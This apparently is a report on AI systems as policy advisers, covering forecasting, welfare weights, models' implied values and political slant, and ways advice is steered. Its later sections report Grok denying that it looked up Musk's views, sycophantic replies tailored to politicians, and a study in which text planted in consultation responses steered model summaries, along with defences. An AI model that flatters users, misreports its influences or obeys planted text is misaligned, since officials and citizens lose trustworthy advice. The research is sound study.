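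Progress in AI itself has been an exception, and according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A government planning unemployment benefits or retraining for the next decade needs to forecast AI progress.

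Harford adds that experts and decision-makers learn how a plan might fail when they work through several possible futures together, and that officials miss this if they receive only a number, such as a 30 per cent chance of recession.

### What will happen and what a policy would cause

The mayor needs to know what effect free buses would have, which a good forecast of bus use doesn't show. A plain forecast gives the chance that the city will meet its target for bus use next year. A conditional forecast gives that chance if the mayor makes buses free. A causal forecast estimates how much making buses free would itself change that chance.

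Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose fuel is equally likely to be expensive or cheap next year. The mayor is much more likely to make buses free if fuel is expensive, but expensive fuel leads more people to take the bus even when they have to pay. Suppose also that free fares make no difference to whether the city meets its target. The table shows 100 equally likely futures.

| | Futures with free buses | Target met in | Futures with paid fares | Target met in |
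|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel expensive | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Fuel cheap | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 34 | 50 | 16 |

Suppose that making buses free has no effect on whether a city meets its target. The chance is 80 per cent when fuel is expensive and 20 per cent when it is cheap, whether or not buses are free. If buses are more likely to become free when fuel is expensive, an accurate forecaster could still give the city a 68 per cent chance if buses become free and a 32 per cent chance if they don't. An adviser that reported only those two overall figures could lead the mayor to waste money on free buses without making a forecasting error.

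Comparing futures that have the same fuel price solves this problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander about a similar method, in which an AI makes a forecast for every combination of the factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. The answer will still be wrong if the list leaves out an important factor. At least one company already tries something like this, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works.

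AI models also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on plain ones when the institute tested them in about late 2025, and they seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. The researchers told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI is probably still behind the best superforecasters. They are working on a new test.

Causal forecasts are harder to test, because once a city makes its buses free, nobody can see what would have happened if it had kept charging fares. For this reason, *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that policy simulations can't be tested in the usual way, by comparing a model's predictions with outcomes.

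The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems with Freeciv, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, as many times as they like. This should show whether AI systems can tell causal questions from conditional ones, but not whether they understand a real economy, whose rules nobody has written down.

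Another way to test a model is to have it predict the results of a randomized trial before seeing them. In a trial of a benefit, for example, researchers choose at random who receives it, and the people who don't receive it show roughly what would have happened without it. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 this way on 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

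That is impressive for an old model, but survey experiments typically measure how people answer questions after reading something. Policies such as free buses or a job-training scheme must change what people do over months or years, and other people react to those changes. Good predictions of survey answers are therefore only weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of social policy.

### Simulating how people would respond

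Some researchers use language models to stand in for the public. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare ways of reducing three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

The study started with three short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years in the future. A model rewrote each story as if the government had adopted a particular set of measures. Another model rated how severe the harm was in each version and how many people it affected. A search program then looked for the sets of measures that did best on harm reduction, cost and popularity. For political manipulation alone, there were just over 2 billion possible sets.

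The model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. In an earlier set of stories, individual raters had barely agreed with each other. A model can predict the average rating quite well even when it predicts individual ratings poorly.

Barnett and colleagues state that these ratings measure perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction. Readers may find a model's story less alarming when a new law works in it, but that doesn't show whether the law would work in reality. The researchers therefore suggest using the method early on, to choose options worth studying properly.

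The best set of measures also depended heavily on the weights the researchers chose. The program usually picked one or two measures when harm reduction, cost and popularity counted equally, but 11 on average when only harm reduction counted. The larger sets included some measures that the researchers had judged unworkable, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts.

Earlier research reviewed by Barnett and colleagues suggests that language models are more accurate about average behaviour than about the behaviour of particular groups, especially marginalised ones. This is a serious limitation for social policy, which often concerns people who differ from the average, such as disabled people or recent immigrants.

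An accurate simulation could be dangerous too. Luo and colleagues imagine a model of how immigrants respond to policy. One government could use it to learn which support helps immigrants find work and housing, while another could use it to plan deportations. Because errors are hard to catch and no one can assume good intentions, Luo and colleagues want three conditions met before a simulation informs policy.

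Governments must not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, because the data behind them may record past discrimination. For example, records will show few bus passengers in a district that the city never served properly, and a model trained on those records may predict that few people there would use a better service. Once that result is in an official document, later models may include it as an established fact. Luo and colleagues would allow such a simulation to play a significant role only if its developers had checked it against what the community reports, gathered data with the community, and disclosed what the model can't capture.

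Luo and colleagues also want the people being simulated to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and to be able to challenge the results before anyone uses them. Residents may notice mistaken assumptions that technical reviewers miss, such as that people will use a convenient bus route even if it feels unsafe at night. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strong, because people also mispredict their own behaviour, as when a commuter says she would take a free bus but goes on driving.

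The remaining condition is accountability, which requires the official record to name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and checked it. Whoever commissioned it must not control the checking, and the people affected need a formal way to contest its use. Otherwise the developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can each blame the others for a harmful decision. Luo and colleagues offer no evidence that their conditions would make simulations more accurate, but independent checking would at least make it harder for a government to hide a flawed simulation.

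### Judging between proposals

Later events don't give a simple right answer about which of two proposals was better, so researchers usually compare a model's choices with those of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) did this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing.

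Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and another, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five percentage points, so the exact ranking means little. But the models showed no sign of the rapid improvement seen in forecasting contests over the previous year.

Part of the reason may be that developers can train a model on thousands of questions with known answers, such as calculations or questions about past events, but have far fewer reliable examples of good judgment. If so, a model could keep improving at forecasts and calculations while remaining mediocre at choosing between proposals, and an official who saw only its forecasts would have no way to tell.

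Choices between social policies are probably even harder to score than choices between research projects, because experts who agree on every effect may still weigh the gains differently.

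## Where value judgements enter a recommendation

To turn predicted effects into a recommendation, an adviser needs a rule for adding up gains and losses to different people. Economists call this a social welfare function. It turns everyone's situation under a policy, often just their incomes, into a single number, and the adviser recommends the policy with the highest number.

The simplest rule for scoring a policy adds up everyone's gains in money. Another counts only the gain to the worst-off person, so a policy that makes millions of people richer scores zero unless that person also gains. Between these extremes, an analyst can multiply each person's gain by a welfare weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the same gain to someone else, and then add up the results.

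### A worked example

Suppose half the people in a country have incomes of £10,000 a year and the other half have £100,000. Policy A would give each richer person £3,000, and Policy B would give each poorer person £1,000. The government can afford only one, and everyone accepts these forecasts.

The usual reason for weighting is that an extra pound makes less difference to someone who already has plenty. Economists often assume that its value is inversely proportional to income raised to a power, η (eta). If η is 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, it is worth a tenth as much to someone with ten times the income. For any η, a pound to the poorer of these two people counts 10^η times as much as a pound to the richer.

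| η | How many times as much a poorer person's pound counts | B's weighted gain per person | A's gain per person | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | A |
| 0.48 | 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Tie |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,000 | B |
| 1.3 | 20 | 20,000 | 3,000 | B |
| 1.5 | 32 | 32,000 | 3,000 | B |

B comes out ahead when 10^η is greater than 3, which means η is above about 0.48. The table values every pound of a £1,000 gain equally, although the last pound is worth a little less than the first. An exact calculation slightly reduces B's lead, but the threshold is still about 0.48.

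A system that reports only "A has the larger net benefit" has chosen η = 0.

The main defence of adding up unweighted pounds is the compensation test. A policy passes if those who gain could, in principle, compensate those who lose and still be better off. Choosing A over B costs each poorer person £1,000. Each richer person could hand over that £1,000 and still gain £2,000, so A passes.

If the richer group pays, everyone does at least as well as under B, so A is hard to object to. But the test requires only that the richer group could pay. If the government adopts A and never collects the money, the poorer group gets no compensation. Collecting it also requires administrators and may discourage work. "Choose A" and "choose A, then tax the gains and pay the poorer group" are therefore different recommendations, and a minister who hears the first should ask whether the adviser was assuming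 the second.

A rule has to deal with more than income. Someone must also decide whether people abroad count, how much a benefit in thirty years is worth today, and what price to put on clean air or an hour of a carer's time. Some of these choices look like bookkeeping, such as whether to treat lower carbon emissions as a benefit or higher emissions as a cost. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, warns that this choice changes the ratio of benefits to costs. A scheme with £100 million of other benefits, £50 million of costs and £20 million worth of avoided emissions has a ratio of 2.4 if the £20 million is added to the benefits and 3.3 if it is subtracted from the costs, though the net gain is £70 million either way.

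### The weights governments use

The British guidance allows analysts to use welfare weights and gives a formula for calculating them. Analysts divide the national median income by the group's median income, after adjusting both for household size, and raise the result to the power 1.3. With a national median of £30,000, the poorer group in the example would get a weight of about 4.2 and the richer group about 0.21. B would then be worth about £4,200 per person and A about £630.

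In the city choosing between free buses and a wider road, the buses are the better choice if a euro to a poorer household counts more than one and a half times as much as a euro to a better-off one. The British Treasury's formula gives the poorer household that much weight once drivers' incomes are about 37 per cent higher than passengers'. Using it would probably reverse the recommendation.

Analysts who apply the weights must show the unweighted figures next to them. They must also work out "switching values" for their preferred option, meaning how far an assumption would have to move before the option stopped being worthwhile. The 0.48 in the worked example is a switching value. HM Treasury leaves the final balance between total benefit, distribution and risk to decision-makers.

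The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, and the Treasury doesn't use it everywhere. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers how much less to count benefits that arrive later, assumes 1.0 for nearly the same quantity and lists published estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. B wins the worked example at all three values. But if A were worth £12,000 to each richer person, A would win at 1.0 and B at 1.3, so supporters of either policy could cite a Treasury document.

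Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, found that official analysts worldwide rarely use weights, and never do so in transport. Standard transport appraisal tacitly assumes that a unit of benefit is worth the same whoever receives it.

Batley finds the case for weights persuasive but sees serious practical obstacles. Few transport models separate travellers by income, and the income data are too coarse for most models. It is also hard to tell who ends up with the money. If free buses push up rents along the route, landlords capture part of what their tenants save, and an analyst who weights the whole saving by the tenants' incomes will overstate the benefit to poor people. The department has considered a shortcut that uses one average value for each type of trip, defined by purpose, distance and means of transport. Batley objects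 that this would blur the income differences the weights are meant to reflect.

In November 2023 the White House revised Circular A-4, its main guidance on analysing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but the White House withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately how costs and benefits fall on different groups. They rarely do so in any meaningful way, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*.

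Unweighted analysis is especially awkward for social policy. Suppose a rule takes $1,000 from taxpayers and gives it to a poor family. The gain and the loss cancel out, leaving only the cost of administration, so every cash benefit looks like a waste of money. In an article excerpted by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center similarly argue that the required analysis ignores the distributional and fiscal goals behind tax and benefit rules, and that these rules should be exempt.

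*Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that the 2023 weights considerably penalize richer households and could cause large inefficiencies when agencies apply them to property losses. For example, a $100,000 flood wall that protects $50,000 worth of poor people's property would pass a cost-benefit test with a weight of 4, though the owners would be better off with $60,000 in cash. The article also warns that weighting the value of reduced risks to life could lead agencies to protect people unequally.

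### The values implied by a model's choices

If an official asks a language model which policy is better without giving it a formula for comparing them, the recommendation still implies some weighting of the policies' effects, possibly one that nobody chose. Researchers try to infer these weights by giving models thousands of choices and looking for a pattern.

The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

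They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84 per cent. The larger the model, the better such scores predicted its choices, and the less often it went round in circles by choosing x over y, y over z and z over x.

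Mazeika and colleagues compared lives by varying the number of people saved in each country and fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b. Two groups count as equally valued when their curves give equal scores. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives matched one Japanese life. Lives in China ranked above lives in the United States, and lives in Pakistan ranked higher still. The researchers add that the same model may still produce answers denying any such preference when asked directly.

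A later experiment suggests that much of this ranking came from the format of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using two scales. The four-point scale forced the model to prefer one option, and a ranking appeared again. The five-point scale included "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

That result rules out the most alarming reading, in which the model would say unprompted that some nationalities matter less. It is less reassuring about policy advice. A system that must recommend one of two hospitals for funding can't answer "no preference", so a slight preference that never shows up in conversation could still decide the outcome. A model's statement that all lives are equal may therefore be a poor guide to its recommendations.

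The weight a model gives an outcome also depends on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between 50 outcomes. Each model faced the same choices with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, and saving a life ranked above receiving money in every task.

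The rates of exchange between outcomes were much less stable. For each pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was a median of 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The amount of money equivalent to a human life nearly doubled from one task to another. Rankings of human lives and of animals were among the least stable, while rankings of world events such as nuclear war barely changed.

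In the bus example, a shift of that size in the weight given to a poor household's euro would be more than enough to reverse the recommendation. An official could get a different recommendation in a briefing note than in a speech, even if both were based on the same forecasts. Trhlik and colleagues did not test a policy briefing, so their results do not establish which values a model would apply in one.

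He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, tested a case closer to everyday policy analysis. They asked five models how much money a user should accept for an hour's delay to an appointment, with offers from $1 to $25, and changed only the user's country. The models' average answer was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. GLM-5.2's figures were $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa.

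For two of the models, a country's average income explained more than 80 per cent of the variation. This has a respectable economic justification, since an hour's delay costs a high earner more in lost wages. But an adviser that prices time this way in the city will value a well-paid driver's half-hour more than a cleaner's, which favours the road before anyone has discussed fairness. He and colleagues take no position on which approach is fair. They also found that the wording of the question could matter more than the country. With one version, Mistral Large 3 gave $25 for all 193 countries.

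A government also can't assume that a model shares its people's values. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam et al., 2025) compared six models, all now old, with people on 30 everyday tasks that involve a value judgement. On 21 of the tasks, every model differed significantly from the people. Buying a model built at home may not help much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with people from both countries on moral questionnaires, and the models' answers were closer to the Americans'. Any tendency for models to answer more like people from their own country was tiny in comparison.

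Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar values, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Someone who asks several leading models for advice may therefore get answers based on similar values.

### Measuring political slant

A system has a political slant if its answers consistently favour one side of contested political questions. Early tests gave models questionnaires designed for people, including opinion surveys and quizzes that place the respondent on a left-right scale. These are easy to run, but the answers change with the language of the question, the order of the options and the reply format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

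*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such research, reports that models tend to score high on concern for others, conformity and security, and low on power and achievement. But it gives reason to doubt that these scores measure what they would in a person, because theories of human values assume that values stay stable across situations.

Forced choices between policies avoid some of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 policy proposals for the United States, on topics such as health care, education and immigration, and had models choose between them in pairs. For comparison, they had a Llama model imitate the choices of more than 30 politicians and party averages. When plotted together, the results differed mainly along a left-right political axis, and the AI models sat close together, consistent with earlier reports that models lean left.

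This is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 resembled one another politically, but weaker evidence of how far left they were, because the plot relied on a language model's impressions of the politicians. The test also mixes forecasts with values. A model that prefers to abolish the death penalty might put a high value on prisoners' lives, or it might have concluded from the research that executions don't deter murder. Retraining the model to be more even-handed would be sensible in the first case but would make its advice less accurate in the second.

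An official can separate the system's value judgements from its forecasts by supplying the forecasts. In the worked example, the official could keep B at £1,000 for each poorer person and raise A's gain in steps until the system switches from recommending B to recommending A. A switch at £10,000 implies an η of about 1, and a switch at £1,000 implies an η of 0. Given what Trhlik and colleagues found, the official should repeat the test for each kind of document the system will write.

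Any measure of slant also needs a midpoint, which varies by country. Support for tax-funded health care for everyone is ordinary in Britain but left-wing in the United States. A tester could use the midpoint between the main parties, the average voter's view or the view of relevant experts, and a system that looks neutral by one of these standards could look biased by another. Developers can move a model towards whichever midpoint they choose. Mazeika and colleagues reduced one model's political bias by retraining it on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

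### Whether advice can be neutral

The dispute over the American weights shows why an analysis can't be fully neutral. Supporters of unweighted analysis can say that it treats every dollar alike. Supporters of weighting say that weights count everyone's welfare equally, since a weighted dollar stands for the same amount of wellbeing whoever gets it (for example, Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective*, 2025). Both sides are describing equal treatment, but when incomes differ and η is above 0, no rule can treat both dollars and wellbeing equally.

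A system could try to avoid value judgements by refusing to recommend anything, but the government would then probably carry on as before, which also suits some people better than others. Setting out both sides is fairer, but someone has to decide which sides to include. A briefing that shows the results for η = 0 and η = 1.3 leaves out views that don't concern the value of an extra euro. One resident may think drivers have a right to the road their taxes paid for, and another may think the city should first keep its promise to a neighbourhood it has neglected.

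Some advice is less partisan than other advice. If one policy leaves everybody better off than another, it ranks higher under any rule that values people's gains, so the comparison needs no weights. Other comparisons give the same result under every set of weights that people seriously defend, and an AI system can report that too.

Where the answer does depend on the weights, the most useful approximation to neutrality is to report the tipping point. "B is better if a pound matters more than three times as much to someone on £10,000 as to someone on £100,000" uses the same forecasts as "A has the larger net benefit", but it leaves the value judgement to the minister, who ought to make it. An adviser can also apply the same weights to every proposal, whichever party put it forward. Reporting tipping points becomes unwieldy when a decision involves a dozen separate judgements, since few people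 will read a page of them. The adviser then has to choose the few that matter most, which is also a judgement.

### The case for a system that states its weights

MacQuillan, who doubts that AI can address structural problems, warns that calling policy "data-driven" implies a degree of objectivity on contentious matters such as rationing public services. The warning is fair, but it also applies to much human analysis. British transport appraisers assumed that everyone's gains count equally long before language models existed, and most residents affected by a new road have never heard of this assumption.

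In *Definitions, digital, and distance*, Freeguard lists complaints from people in and around policymaking that the process is an opaque "dark art" in which political priorities can dictate the evidence. He thinks AI could make decisions more transparent by recording how officials reached them, or more opaque by hiding the reasons in software.

A human adviser who recommends the road may be unable to say how much weight they gave a poor household's euro. A system that applies a published formula can report the exact weight and quickly redo the calculation with five others. Outsiders can also question a model far more thoroughly than they could any official. Trhlik and colleagues, for example, collected 122,500 choices from each model they tested.

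This argument is strong when the stated weights really produce the recommendation. A language model may write "I have given everyone equal weight" at the top of its answer without having done so. It is safer to use the model only for forecasting, then put its forecasts into a separate formula whose weights a named official has entered and published. Anyone can then check the calculation and try other weights, including ones gathered from the public. A team of human economists could do all of this with a spreadsheet, so the openness comes from the published formula rather than the AI. A government that buys an AI adviser without such a formula doesn't gain that openness.

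## How advice can be steered, by people or by the system itself

Publishing the weights protects them from manipulation, but not the estimates they are applied to. In the city, free buses beat the road by 40 to 30 when a poor household's euro counts double. Someone who wants the road can keep that weight and lower the estimated saving for bus passengers from €20 million to just under €15 million, so that the road wins under a formula most residents accept.

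A controller could do this at any of six points.

| Point of influence | Who holds it | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, the governments that regulate it and, indirectly, anyone who publishes enough text | A consistent slant over many questions, but rarely its cause |
| Standing instructions | The developer and the office that runs the system | The exact wording, if it is public; otherwise, at best, a difference from the same model without the instructions |
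| Approved sources | Whoever approves the list, and whoever writes the documents on it | Missing evidence, if the list is public |
| Choice of method | The analysts who set up the work | A different result from the same documents, if the analysts publish their procedure |
| Wording of the question | The official who asks | A different answer to a reworded question, if the original wording is public |
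| Choice of answer to publish | The minister or the press office | Almost nothing without a complete log |

### Training

A developer can change a model's advice by changing its training data, but a government that controls its press also has some influence. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents in the Chinese section, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matches in the data.

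To test the effect of such text, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model whose original training data included little Chinese. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect.

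The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. This alone doesn't prove that state media caused the gap, because ordinary Chinese writing may also be kinder to China than English writing is. There is also no evidence that Beijing set out to manipulate American models. But governments now have a reason to try, and it may be easiest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

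China also regulates its own models directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Developers must pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

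Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was based on a version from before the rules took effect. Both facts fit the view that the rules cause the refusals, although Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove it.

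An omission is harder to notice than a refusal to answer. One Chinese model described how the government manages the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Similarly, an official who asked why a pension reform had failed might not notice that the answer left out the protests against it.

American models restrict political content too, and less consistently. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, most of them American. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent when it was in a freer one. Osmonbekov reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can choose whether their models refuse such requests.

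### Standing instructions

Anyone with access to a model's standing instructions can change its answers within minutes, whereas retraining it is slow and expensive. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk. In May, an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to its instructions, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the passage.

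Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. It issued new instructions on 11 July, then on 15 July restored an earlier set that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

The New York Times measured how Grok's instructions changed its answers by asking it 41 political questions under instructions from different dates. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May instructions, it said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics, but under the 6 July instructions, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

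By 11 July more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). So Grok's owner didn't get everything he wanted, even with full control of the instructions. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the instructions caused most of the slant.

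Outsiders could run this test because xAI's instructions were public and anyone could pay to question the model. Few people could test a cabinet's private adviser this way. Its instructions might also look harmless, such as "Give priority to proposals that support economic growth", which mentions no party or project but would help the road.

### Approved sources

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When one user asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it first searched Musk's posts on X. According to xAI, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and published the change.

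Journalists at the news agency AFP found that Grok looked up Musk's views on some questions but not on most. When someone asked Grok whether it was programmed to do this, its answer was no, according to AFP's report on SpaceDaily. Asking a system what influenced it is therefore a poor check. Users found out about the lookups because they could see Grok's searches.

A list of approved sources, like the one the UAE's Cabinet uses, would stop a system from reading its owner's posts. It also lets whoever approves the list decide the answer without drawing attention. If the city's list includes the road builders' traffic studies but no survey of bus passengers, the system can summarise every document accurately and still recommend the wrong project.

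People who write the documents also have influence, because a model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which a model wrote consensus statements for small groups on questions such as the minimum wage. He replaced one person's opinion with text designed to push the statement towards or away from a policy, then compared the new statement with the original.

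A push in favour of the policy turned ambiguous statements into support in 79 per cent of cases, and opposing statements into support in 58 per cent. The advice was therefore easiest to steer on the closest questions, where a government most needs an honest summary. Direct orders worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics.

Without defences, the inserted text changed the position of 57.9 per cent of one Llama model's statements. Gudiño-Rosero cut this to 20.2 per cent by screening the opinions for suspicious text, converting them into structured summaries and training the model to count the views on each side before writing. However, these defences also changed about 15 per cent of statements when nobody had interfered. He tested only small, cheap models, and stronger ones may resist better. Still, any respondent could try this in a consultation like Britain's defence review,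 where AI helped to analyse more than 8,000 answers.

### Choice of method

Analysts can also get different briefings from the same documents without any tampering. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) used four methods to find the main themes in 63 United Nations texts about AI. To find themes, an analyst labels important passages and then groups the labels.

| Method | What it produced | Main drawback |
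|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the texts | The deepest reading, including assumptions the texts left unstated | Slow |
| Analysts worked with a customised GPT-4 | 713 labels, which the analysts grouped into 12 themes | The model followed instructions inconsistently and needed checking throughout |
| A program sent each text to a GPT model | 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which became 9 after merging | Someone had to write the rules for merging |
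| A statistical model looked for words that occur together | 14 rough topics | It gave no quotations that anyone could check |

Turobov and Coyle found no technical ground for choosing between the four, so an institution has to decide how much weight to give speed, cost, depth and human control. They also point out that whoever writes the rules for merging themes decides which themes exist. Suppose dozens of residents tell the city they feel unsafe at bus stops after dark. If, under the rules, those comments count as "comfort", the mayor may never hear that residents are worried about safety.

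All four methods found the same core subjects: human rights, ethics, security, international cooperation and sustainable development. So the choice of method is probably more likely to hide a smaller concern than to change the main subject of a briefing. An outsider with the documents and the written procedure could repeat the work using other merging rules and see which concerns reappeared.

### Wording of the question and sycophancy

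Officials can unknowingly steer a system by revealing their views. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch gave a model two emails from the offices of German politicians who were preparing for a hearing on AI regulation. Each office asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Saskia Esken's office (centre-left SPD) was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Friedrich Merz's office (centre-right CDU) was that it favoured caution. Both replies expressed medium confidence.

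AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed different worries about regulation, so the names may not have been the cause. Either way, the evidence on regulation was the same, so the model should have described it the same way. This was a small test, and similar changes had no effect in other cases.

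Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for leaders, because their views are widely known and their staff already have reasons to agree with them. Suppose the mayor, who promised during the election to widen the road, asks, "How would widening the road help residents?" The system lists the benefits, and the mayor takes the list as independent support. The same model would have given a very different briefing if the mayor had asked, "What could go wrong if we widened the road?" A mayor who asks only the first question may not be trying to deceive anyone, and the answer may mislead the mayor more than anyone else.

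Asking both questions would expose much of the problem, but outsiders rarely know what an official asked. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested the questions he had asked in his official role, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role.

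### Choice of which answer to publish

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a system supports widening the road in 20 per cent of runs. The chance of at least one supportive answer in ten separate runs is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If a leading question raises support to 50 per cent, three runs are enough for an 87.5 per cent chance.

A mayor who publishes only the supportive answer tells residents very little. Suppose residents think the system is equally likely to support the road in 80 per cent of runs or in 20 per cent. If the mayor promises to run it once and publish the result, a supportive answer raises the chance that the 80 per cent rate is the true one from 50 to 80 per cent. If he can run it ten times and publish whichever answer he likes, a supportive answer raises that chance only to about 53 per cent, because he would usually get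 at least one at either rate.

The published answer would be genuine, so checking it for mistakes wouldn't reveal that it had been selected. Someone with the same model, instructions and documents could repeat the question and see how rare that answer was, but governments seldom release all three.

No well-documented case has emerged of a government running a model repeatedly and publishing the answer it preferred, which is unsurprising because the evidence would be in private logs. New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch.

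A government can also use an answer and leave out its warnings. In April 2025, observers noticed that the formula behind new American tariffs matched one that several chatbots suggested for addressing trade deficits. The chatbots had also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove officials got the formula from a chatbot.

### Whether slanted advice changes decisions

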